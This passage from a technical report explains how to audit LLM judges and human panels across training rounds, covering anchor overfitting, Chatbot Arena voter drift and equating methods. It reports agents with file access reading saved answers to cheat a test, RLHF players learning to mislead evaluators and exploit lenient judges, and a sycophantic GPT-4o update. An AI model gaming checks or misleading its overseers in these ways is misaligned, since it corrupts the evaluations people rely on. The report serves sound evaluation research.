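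*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a similar failure with a judge of software quality. The judge's developers tuned its prompt on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the human scores on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54 directories. If the full set included the same 15 results, the judge matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The gap between 80% and 41% is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

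But overfitting may not explain the whole gap. Senior engineers scored only the 15 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the lower agreement could come from that model's mistakes. Each result also comes from a single run.

Anchors can influence a judge even if they never enter its training data, because researchers may use them to choose between versions of the judge. Suppose researchers have ten versions, each with a true agreement rate of 70%, and pick the one that agrees best with 50 anchors. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will score about 80% on average, although it is no better than the others. Double Ratchet's ten reference items had this problem, because the program used them to choose between metrics. Researchers therefore need one set of anchors for tuning and choosing judges and another only for reporting results.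 The second set can't be tiny, since with eight items one verdict moves the agreement rate by 12.5 percentage points.

A judge may also have seen items from a public dataset before the run began. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen judge correctly identified 29% of the research proposals, up from 12% for its predecessor. This doesn't prove that the proposals were in its training data, but newly written anchors would avoid that risk.

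A deliberately wrong label can reveal a leak. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that agents with file access found the saved answers to a test on contracts and passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. One of the expected answers was a mistake that no honest analysis would produce, so passing that case exposed the cheating. Researchers could add a few absurd labels to an anchor set, leave them out of the agreement rate, and investigate any judge that matches them.

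## How human voters' standards rose on Chatbot Arena

Li's anchor set relies on human labels, and several of the earlier studies used people to check a language-model judge. These methods work best if people apply the same standard throughout. Chatbot Arena voters' standards changed, and Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu measured by how much and tested possible causes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*.

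### Votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or votes that both are bad, and then learns the models' names. Choosing one answer is a relative verdict, while "both are bad" is an absolute one, because the voter is comparing the answers with their own standard.

The researchers kept only pairs of frozen models, meaning dated versions that suppliers publish as fixed and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted a straight line:

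"both are bad" share = the pair's own baseline + β × months

Each pair has its own baseline, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and the average share was 17.1%.

Across all votes, the "both are bad" share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models improved so much that a typical one from the last month would score about 78% against a typical one from the first. Voters became harsher as the models got better, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so neither shows up in the raw share.

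A simpler comparison gives the same result without a fitted line. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.48 points a month.

The size of the trend is less certain than its direction. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and half of all votes went to pairs that stayed on the site for about two months or less, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping ones. Among pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

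### How a higher threshold changes the votes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a threshold r that an answer must reach. The vote is "both are bad" if

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise goes to the better answer, leaving ties aside. In this invented example, the threshold rises from 4 to 6.

| Comparison | Quality of A | Quality of B | Vote at threshold 4 | Vote at threshold 6 |
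|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | B | B |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | A | Both bad |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | A | Both bad |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | B | Both bad |

The "both are bad" share rises from zero to half, although no answer has changed. A wins four of the six decisive votes at first and two of three later, so its share stays at 67%. But whether the share stays the same depends on which comparisons drop out. If A had also won comparison 6, its share would have fallen from 83% to 67%, and A would have seemed to get worse. The researchers expected relative verdicts to stay stable for a different reason, which is that people comparing two answers side by side don't need to remember a standard.

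The 2024 votes fit that expectation. From January to August, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to 1.9 points for the total change. The "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points over the same months. The 2023 votes are less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. So about half of the period provides good evidence that relative verdicts were stable.

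More "both are bad" votes could also mean that voters had begun to read more closely and notice more flaws. The votes don't distinguish this from a higher threshold, but the difference matters for a panel. Closer reading mainly leads voters to reject more flawed answers, which makes the panel more accurate. A higher threshold also leads them to reject more answers that are sound but ordinary. The researchers suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two apart.

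### Prompts, model settings and page design

Voters may have started asking harder questions. The public log omits the text of prompts but records their language, whether they involve code or mathematics, and seven signs of difficulty. Adjusting for these and for the length of the prompt and conversation lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts without follow-up questions, the trend was 1.30 points a month.

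These adjustments would miss any important feature that the log doesn't record, and the recorded features explain only 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Under a standard assumption about how recorded and unrecorded features are related, the two sets together would have to explain about 23% of that variation to bring the trend to zero.

A supplier can also change a frozen model's hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. The researchers looked for signs of this by checking whether each model's answers had become longer or shorter. Only 8 of the 40 models had stable lengths, and the trend for pairs of those 8 was 1.16. Changed settings could account for some of the difference from 1.71, but the pairs behind the two figures also cover different models and dates.

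Changes to the website are a less likely cause. Its developers edited the voting page 56 times, including 11 major edits. The "both are bad" share moved an average of 1.6 points up or down at the major edits, and by the same amount at 36 dates without one. Between edits, the trend was still 1.03 points a month.

The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61. In the last week of the log, for unexplained reasons, daily votes rose by about 30% and the "both are bad" share jumped by nearly 9 points. Leaving out that week lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

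### Returning voters and newcomers

If enthusiasts had voted first and sceptics later, the share could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The researchers therefore followed 24,508 voter identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month. Within the same identifier, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes from the same identifier on the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30, though with a standard error of 0.68. The identifiers come from network addresses, so people in the same office may share an identifier, and one person may have several.

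Newcomers also became stricter. Among voters' first recorded votes, the share rose by 1.25 points a month. These voters had no earlier votes on record, so experience of voting on the site is unlikely to explain their strictness. The researchers suggest that people judge a model against their experience of AI in general, which was improving quickly. But the log doesn't record what other systems people had used, and the average quality of models on the site rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

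A single strong example made little difference. Voters were no harsher right after a comparison that included a stronger model.

These results suggest that neither keeping the same people on a long-running panel nor recruiting new people for each round holds the standard fixed.

### Subtracting the drift

If voters become stricter towards all models alike, votes on some models can correct the scores of others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each:

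1. They set aside all the votes on one model.
2. From the remaining frozen pairs, they estimated how much the "both are bad" share had changed each month.
3. They subtracted these monthly changes from the verdicts on the model they had set aside.
4. They measured the trend that remained.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. The correction cut the average rise by 86%, to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise afterward, and one had a significant fall.

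Suppose a model's share rises from 15% in January to 22% in June, while the share for the other pairs rises by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected June figure of 16%, so only 1 point of the 7-point rise is specific to that model.

The correction would work equally well if harder prompts had caused the shared rise, so its success doesn't prove that the voters changed. But someone measuring a model's progress can remove the shared part without knowing its cause.

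Subtracting the same number of points from every model assumes that rising standards affect them all equally. In the threshold model, a higher bar mainly affects answers close to it, so an excellent player would lose little, and the full correction would make it look better than it is. On Arena, the rise was almost the same for the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of pairs, at 1.63, 1.76 and 1.75 points. With a smaller panel, choosing reference outputs similar in quality to the new ones can reduce the risk.

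### Using a panel across training rounds

Whether drift matters depends partly on how long the run lasts. If a panel judges 400 outputs per round and rejects about 17%, the sampling error is about 1.9 points. At Arena's rate, standards would move by 0.8 points in two weeks, which is less than the sampling error, but by about 10 points in six months. A panel that sees better outputs every round might adapt faster than Arena's voters, though. To help settle this, the researchers propose showing people stronger or weaker AI systems and then having them rate the same saved answers.

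The safest method is to wait until training ends and then have the panel judge outputs from every round in one shuffled batch. Any change in standards during the judging then affects all rounds about equally. If developers need verdicts during the run, the panel can judge the same saved prompts and answers again in each round. This is stricter than using frozen models, which still receive new prompts. The researchers also recommend asking separately which answer is better and whether each answer is acceptable.

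Repeated items also show how much people's verdicts vary by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between two answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Such choices can therefore be stable on average but unreliable individually. Absolute ratings can also vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

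A small set of repeats may not reveal drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, used two annotators, who labelled some of the examples "annoying". One annotator gave that label to 5.6% of recent examples in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Among 80 hidden repeats, the same annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none back, which could easily be chance. A rise of 4.4 points would add only three or four "annoying" labels among 80 items, so the repeats couldn't show whether the annotator had become stricter or the second batch was worse.

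### People misled by a trained player

A panel can keep the same standards and still become less accurate, because training can make the player's mistakes harder for people to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this with human evaluators. Its models are now old, but its design is still useful because it uses people where Zhou used a frozen judge.

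In the first task, the player chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the player wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. The passage questions had reference answers from people who had no time limit, and the programs had a full set of tests.

Each player trained against an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the passages, the stand-in was a reward model trained either on human judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, it was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Then 35 readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

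| | Change in human approval | Human error rate | Human false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the player got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the player failing different questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than they would have been by guessing.

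Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those from before, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. Incorrect programs from before training usually failed an evaluator's first test, but some from after training passed all of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 27% of the full tests, while the untrained player's program for the same problem passed 58%. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own few tests.

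When the players trained on correct answers instead, their accuracy improved and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the training set-up caused much of this result. The program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens (word-pieces), although the average passage had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward a persuasive argument without being able to check it.

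Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer player and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the player couldn't learn the task, but the older player or its lack of step-by-step reasoning may also have contributed to the original failure.

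The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the other two players. They found that the shortening was less severe in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the problems. In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the original team says that shortened inputs are common in training and that they withheld the passages on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read a long source.

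The dispute is mainly about how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead people. The human verdicts still show that an unchanged panel can accept more wrong outputs after the model is trained. But the size of the increase can't be applied to a run in which player and judge both see the information they need. It is more relevant to loops in which the judge can't see the facts behind an answer.

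Later evidence from other systems supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top evaluator rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also increased. It doesn't measure how often evaluators accepted something false. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Written comments from experts can therefore point to problems that approval rates miss.

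As with a model judge, researchers can find new ways of misleading the panel only in fresh outputs, so they need to check some of the panel's latest verdicts against known answers or the verdicts of experts who have enough time.

### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing organisations have long had to compare essays and other written answers marked by different people in different years. Their usual check is trend scoring, in which current raters mark a sample of old answers again. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) describe several ways to choose the sample, such as taking equal numbers of answers with each original mark, keeping the original proportions, or combining the two. Mixing the old answers, unlabelled, with new ones stops raters from treating them differently.

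The choice of sample can make raters' standards appear to drift. Suppose 80% of answers deserve to pass, and raters make the wrong decision 10% of the time. They pass 74% of the answers in the first year. An organisation then selects equal numbers of passes and fails for re-marking, so the original pass rate in the sample is 50%. Raters with the same standards will now pass about 61% of the sample and seem more lenient, because many of the original fails were good answers that raters had marked wrongly.

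Giving the passes and fails their original weights of 74% and 26% restores the expected pass rate to 74%. Agreement between the old and new marks needs the same correction, since it would be 77% in the equal sample and 82% in a proportional one. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) found in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that both agreement rates and the usual t-test can mislead for this reason. Reweighting corrects their expected values, but the ordinary margins of error may still be wrong. Researchers who choose a panel's saved outputs by their earlier verdicts face the same problem, which they can avoid by sampling at random.

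If the raters' standards really have changed, the organisation can adjust the new scores. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that the difference between the two groups' average marks determines the size of the adjustment. The adjustment is meant to make the years comparable, whichever group marked more accurately. The Arena correction works the same way, but uses frozen models instead of old essays.

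Drift among professional raters can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019) on a large testing programme. In total, drift changed students' results by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points, or under a quarter of 1% of the range. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and has an interest in such a result, though the study appeared in the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. The figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's, because it measures change in scaled scores and Arena's measures a rate of rejection. On essays, raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, so a panel that marks accuracy, clarity and usefulness separately needs to check each one for drift.

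## A worked audit of a self-play run

In the earlier cases, researchers usually held only one or two things fixed, so they could not rule out some explanations. The following example combines their methods, and all its figures are invented. A language model trains for four rounds on mathematical word problems, writing an explanation with each answer. Training also updates its judge every round.

### Saving and scoring

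The audit takes five steps:

1. Before training, the researchers set aside 1,000 questions with known answers. Neither the questions nor the answers enter training.
2. They save the player and the judge before training and after rounds 2 and 4, along with the judge's instructions and the player's sampling settings.
3. After the run, each saved player answers every question once.
4. Each saved judge accepts or rejects all 3,000 answers without seeing the correct ones, which makes 9,000 verdicts.
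5. A program compares the answers with the answer key.

The table gives the share of answers that each judge accepts and, in the last column, the share that are correct.

| | Judge 0 | Judge 2 | Judge 4 | Hidden check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | **0.51** | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 | 0.58 | **0.55** | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Player 4 | 0.66 | 0.63 | **0.80** | 0.51 |

For tasks without an answer key, a human panel could fill in the last column by judging the outputs of all three players in one shuffled batch.

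### Reading the table

The training loop produces only the scores on the bold diagonal, because each player is scored only by the judge from its own round. On the hidden check, accuracy rose by 10 points in the first two rounds and by only 1 point in the last two. The diagonal rises from 0.51 to 0.55 and then to 0.80, which suggests nearly the opposite pattern, a slow start followed by a breakthrough.

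The answers are the same across each row, so any difference comes from the judge. Judge 2 was stricter than judge 0 by 3 points for all three players. Judge 4 was more lenient than judge 2 by 11 points on the answers of players 0 and 2, and by 17 points on player 4's.

Each column uses the same judge throughout. Under judge 0, the pass rate rose by 7 points in the first half of the run and 8 points in the second. Someone with only this frozen judge would conclude that the player had improved steadily.

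The two-term split gives the following result for each half of the run:

| | Player's gain under the earlier judge | Judge's change on the new answers | Rise on the diagonal | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 0 to 2 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.10 |
| Rounds 2 to 4 | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.25 | +0.01 |

The judge was stricter in the first half of the run, so its scores understated a real gain. In the second half it was more lenient, which added to a false gain. The judge–truth gap on the diagonal narrowed from 0.11 to 0.05 before widening to 0.29, so an audit that stopped at round 2 would have found nothing wrong.

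The hidden answers also give the false-positive rates, which explain why the frozen judge's two similar gains have different causes.

| | Judge 0 | Judge 2 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Player 2 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Player 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Judge 0 accepts 90% of correct answers from every player. If it also accepts 25% of wrong ones, a 10-point rise in accuracy should add 0.10 × (0.90 − 0.25), or 6.5 points, to its pass rate. This accounts for nearly all of the 7-point rise in pass rate in the first half. In the second half, accuracy rose by 1 point, which should have added less than 1 point to the pass rate, but the pass rate rose by 8. The rest of that rise is exploitation, because it comes from wrong answers that judge 0 now accepts more often.

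The last column of the false-positive table shows that the change of judge between rounds 2 and 4 raised the false-positive rate by 17 points on player 2's wrong answers and by 29 points on player 4's. The judge's leniency therefore grew more for the kind of mistake that player 4 makes. A larger rise for player 4 in the pass rates could have meant that the judge had become better at recognising good work, but that can't explain the difference here because the false-positive rates cover only wrong answers.

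A stricter or more lenient judge is better only if it agrees with the answer key more often. On player 0's answers, judge 0 agrees with the key 81% of the time, judge 2 84% and judge 4 77%. Judge 2, the stricter judge, was therefore an improvement, and the researchers could go back to it.

The 1-point rise in accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so the true gain in the second half could be as large as 5 points. Even that would be far below the 25-point rise on the diagonal.

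Part of this risk was measurable before training. Zhou multiplies the judge's starting false-positive rate by the share of answers that are wrong, and ranks set-ups by the result. In the example, it is 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.15. The ranking fits a run in which Llama 3.1 8B was both player and judge. Its starting false-positive rate was 0.13, compared with 0.65 for Qwen3 4B, and its pass rate drifted less from accuracy. The measure ranks set-ups by risk but doesn't predict how large the gap between pass rate and accuracy will become.

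### What each signal does under each cause

Few runs have an answer key for every output, so researchers often rely on less direct signals. The next table shows how each signal usually moves when only one thing has changed. "Prompts" means the tasks given to the player, since an edit to the judge's instructions counts as a change of judge. A dagger marks a reading that fits more than one cause.

| Signal | Real gain | Exploitation of an unchanged judge | More lenient judge | Stricter judge | Changed prompts |
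|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge's score on old outputs | Same | Same | Up | Down | Same |
| Frozen judge's score on new outputs | Up † | Up † | Same | Same | Up or down † |
| Current judge's false-positive rate on new outputs | Same or up † | Up † | Up † | Down † | Up or down † |
| Current judge's agreement with human labels on old outputs | Same | Same | Up or down † | Up or down † | Same |
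| Win rate over the round 0 player, same prompts, outside judge | Up † | Up if the outside judge shares the weakness † | Same | Same | About the same |
| Answer length | Up or down † | Often up † | Same at first | Same at first | Up or down † |
| Output variety | Often down † | Often down † | Same at first | Same at first | Up or down † |

The entries "same at first" apply until the player has trained against the changed judge. After that, length and variety can move too.

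The first row is the most useful for detecting a change of judge, because neither the player nor the prompts can affect it. The other rows are harder to interpret. Length, for instance, doesn't reliably move in one direction. Outputs grew longer in Zhou's inflated Gemma runs, but in the Qwen runs the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so an alarm for increasing length would have missed them.

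Each of the following patterns fits two causes, and one further measurement usually separates them.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen judge's score rises | Real gain, or exploitation | Known answers or human labels for the new outputs |
| The score rises after the prompts change | Better player, or easier prompts | The starting player's score on the new prompts |
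| The current judge's false-positive rate rises | Exploitation, or a more lenient judge | The frozen judge's rate on the same wrong answers |
| The frozen judge's false-positive rate rises | Exploitation, or a real gain that removed the obvious mistakes | The rate on questions that both players get wrong |
| The training score stays flat | No progress, or real progress under a stricter judge | The frozen judge's score on the new outputs |
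| Win rate and answer length rise together | Real gain, or an outside judge that favours length | A length-controlled win rate, then human comparisons |
| Output variety falls | Growing skill, or a narrow set of outputs that the judge likes | Accuracy on the same prompts |

The false-positive rate can rise even when the player really improves, because the easiest mistakes disappear first, as they did with Double Ratchet's database queries. Counting only questions that the player got wrong both before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, removes this effect.

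Suppose that in the invented run, the player gave an average of 2.7 different final answers in eight attempts at a question in round 2, and 1.3 in round 4. Accuracy barely changed, so the player had mostly become more consistent about answers it already gave, including wrong ones.

Changes in the prompts can distort the diagonal further. Many loops write new tasks every round, so each round's score in the training log comes from different questions. Suppose the log showed 0.86 for round 4 instead of the audit's 0.80. The researchers could give the round 4 tasks to player 0 and have judge 0 score the answers. A pass rate of 0.57, compared with 0.51 on the audit questions, would mean that the new tasks were easier by about the same 0.06.

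There is usually more than one cause, as in the second half of the invented run. The signals then add up or cancel out, so the diagnostic table is only a guide to where to look. The full table of players against judges measures the size of each effect.

### How many items to score

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in a pass rate from 70% to 75%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. If the old judge scores one sample of outputs and the new judge scores another, each sample needs

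n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level (two-sided) and 0.842 from the 80% power. With 0.70 and 0.75, this gives

n = (1.960 × 0.6315 + 0.842 × 0.6305)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,251

or about 2,500 outputs in total.

Having both judges score the same outputs needs far fewer, because only the changed verdicts matter. The usual method is McNemar's test, which compares the number of verdicts that flip in each direction. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a standard formula for the sample size. If a is the share of verdicts that flip to accept and r is the share that flip to reject, then

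n = [1.960 × √(a + r) + 0.842 × √(a + r − (a − r)²)]² / (a − r)²

If 7% flip to accept and 2% to reject, the pass rate still rises by 5 points, but

n = (1.960 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.296)² / 0.05² ≈ 281

so 281 outputs, each scored twice, do the work of about 2,500. Several versions of this formula exist. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares four, which differ mainly in how they estimate the variance when there is a real change.

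The saving depends on how often the judges disagree. In each row below, the net rise is 5 points.

| Flips to accept | Flips to reject | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 7% | 2% | 281 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 15% | 10% | 783 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | 1,254 |

The last row is what we'd expect if the two judges' verdicts were unrelated, and pairing then saves almost nothing per sample. (It still halves the number of outputs, because both judges use the same ones.)

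Changing the judge can flip many verdicts even when the average score barely moves. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average mark for correctness moved by only 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two models gave the same mark to only 70% of the answers. These marks had five levels, so accept-or-reject verdicts would probably change less often. Running both judges on about 100 outputs gives a rough flip rate, and running the old judge twice on the same outputs shows how many of those flips are ordinary variation.

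Pairing the verdicts makes the change in the invented run easier to detect. Judge 0 accepted 510 of player 0's answers, and judge 2 accepted 480 of the same answers. If 50 verdicts flipped to reject and 20 to accept, McNemar's statistic is (50 − 20)² / (50 + 20), or 12.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at 5%. Two separate samples with the same pass rates would differ by only 1.3 standard errors, and the researchers would probably dismiss the change as chance.

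Two players can answer the same questions, though not with the same outputs, so each question gives a pair of verdicts. These usually differ more often than two judges' verdicts on one answer. If the verdict changes from reject to accept on 17.5% of questions and from accept to reject on 12.5%, detecting the 5-point rise in the acceptance rate takes about 940 questions. Zhou tested the Gemma runs this way with 256 questions, which was enough to confirm the rises in the three inflated runs but not a 5.5-point fall in another.

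Comparing false-positive rates can require many outputs because only wrong answers count. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% between two players takes about 294 wrong answers from each. A player that is right half the time produces that many in about 590 outputs, but one that is right 90% of the time needs about 2,940. Researchers can reduce the total by choosing harder questions in advance, though the result then applies only to questions of that difficulty.

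Making five comparisons instead of one raises the required sample from 281 outputs to 418, because each must be tested at the 1% level to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Halving the smallest change worth detecting has a larger effect, roughly quadrupling the sample. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes a rule of thumb from educational testing for choosing that change. A "difference that matters" is traditionally half a unit of the reported score, since rounding can hide anything smaller. An audit can similarly start from the smallest shift that would change a decision, such as whether to keep a new judge.

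None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs. Scoring 10,000 questions from one run makes that run's figures precise, but only repeating the training can show whether other runs would give similar results.

### Replacing an anchor

An anchor can stop working mid-project. A fixed opponent is saturated once the player beats it almost every time, an anchor set has leaked once its labels enter training, and a supplier may withdraw the model used as the outside judge. Switching to a replacement without adjustment would shift the scores in a way that looks like progress or decline. Testing organisations face the same problem when they introduce a new version of an exam, and they adjust scores for the difference in difficulty, which they call equating.

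The simplest design that Moses describes gives both versions of a test to the same people. In an audit, the old and new judges score the same saved outputs. Exam candidates may tire or improve with practice between the two tests, but a model judge that scores each output separately does neither. Human panelists do tire, so half of them need to start with one version and half with the other.

Suppose an outside judge marks answers from 0 to 10 and will soon disappear. On 400 saved outputs, the old judge's marks have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the new judge's have a mean of 7.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The linear conversion is

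old-scale mark = old mean + (old SD / new SD) × (new mark − new mean)

A later player that averages 7.8 under the new judge therefore scores 6.0 + 1.25 × 0.8, or 7.0, on the old scale.

A regression that predicts the old judge's mark from the new one serves a different purpose, and it further multiplies the slope by the correlation between the two judges. If that correlation is 0.8, the same player gets 6.8, and every later gain shrinks by a fifth. Moses separates the two methods because reversing the best prediction of B from A does not give the best prediction of A from B.

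The conversion has its own error, because a different 400 outputs would have given slightly different means and standard deviations. For roughly normal marks, its standard error is

old SD × √[(1 − ρ)(2 + (1 + ρ)z²) / n]

where ρ is the correlation between the judges, n is the number of shared outputs, and z is the new mark's distance from the new mean in standard deviations. Here the error is 0.056 at a mark of 7.8, where z is two-thirds. At two standard deviations above the mean, it is 0.102. A conversion is thus least certain for players much better than those whose outputs went into it.

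If the later player's average comes from 400 new outputs, its sampling error is 0.075. Combined with the conversion error of 0.056, the total is √(0.075² + 0.056²), or 0.094. Scoring 10,000 new outputs would reduce the total only to 0.058, because the conversion error stays the same. The conversion error applies in full when the old judge scored one player and the new judge scored the other, but most of it cancels when the new judge scored both.

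The same conversion also has to fit every player. In the invented run, judge 4's pass rate on answers from players 0 and 2 was 11 points higher than judge 2's. Researchers who had estimated the conversion from those two players would subtract 11 points from player 4's pass rate of 0.80 and get 0.69. Judge 2's actual pass rate for player 4 was 0.63, so the conversion would credit the player with 6 points that came from the judge. Moses lists as a requirement of equating that the result shouldn't depend on which group supplied the data. Researchers can test this by estimating the conversion separately for each saved player. If the results clearly differ, they need to report the two scales separately.

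When an anchor set changes, the old and new versions may share only some items. *Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives an example with two groups of students. Group A averages 72 out of 100 on the first test, and group B averages 77 on the second. On 20 questions that appear in both tests, group A gets 65% right and group B gets 75%. Group B is 10 points ahead on the shared questions but only 5 points ahead overall, which suggests that the second test was about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is considerably oversimplified.

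The groups could also be judges from rounds 2 and 4, scored by their agreement with human labels. The later judge's 5-point lead would then understate its improvement. But 20 shared items are far too few here. Moses repeats a long-standing rule that the shared part should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the test, but this rule assumes that many students answer each question. A judge gives only one verdict per item, so the 10-point difference on 20 items would have a standard error of about 14 points if the verdicts were independent.

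More verdicts on the same items wouldn't remove the error that comes from the choice of items. A study summary from CRESST, an educational testing research centre, reports that the choice of items caused about as much equating error as the choice of students. Testing more students reduces only the error from the choice of students. Adding shared items therefore improves an audit more than scoring a few items repeatedly.

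The shared items also need to resemble the full set. In another of Kolen's examples, two groups are equally good overall, but each is better at a different type of question. If three-quarters of the shared questions are of one type, the group that is better at that type appears 5 points ahead. Anchors taken mostly from round 0's short answers could create the same false difference between judges that treat short and long answers differently.

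The reason for the replacement determines how much of the old anchor is still usable:

- With a saturated opponent, the old results remain valid. The researchers can add a stronger fixed opponent and have it play the old one and several saved players.
- With a leaked anchor set, the judges trained after the leak can't supply the conversion, because their agreement on the old items is too high. Judges saved before the leak can score both sets.
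- With a withdrawn judge, the researchers can still use its recorded verdicts if they also kept the exact outputs that it scored. The new judge scores those outputs again.

Replacing the anchor set adds error each time. If three conversions in a row each have an independent standard error of 0.056, their combined standard error is 0.056 × √3, or 0.097. Kolen recommends "double links", in which a new test shares questions with two earlier ones. A new anchor set can likewise keep some items from the original set and some from the set it replaces. The researchers then convert the new scores to the original scale both directly and through the replaced set. If the results differ by more than their combined error, at least one of the conversions is wrong.
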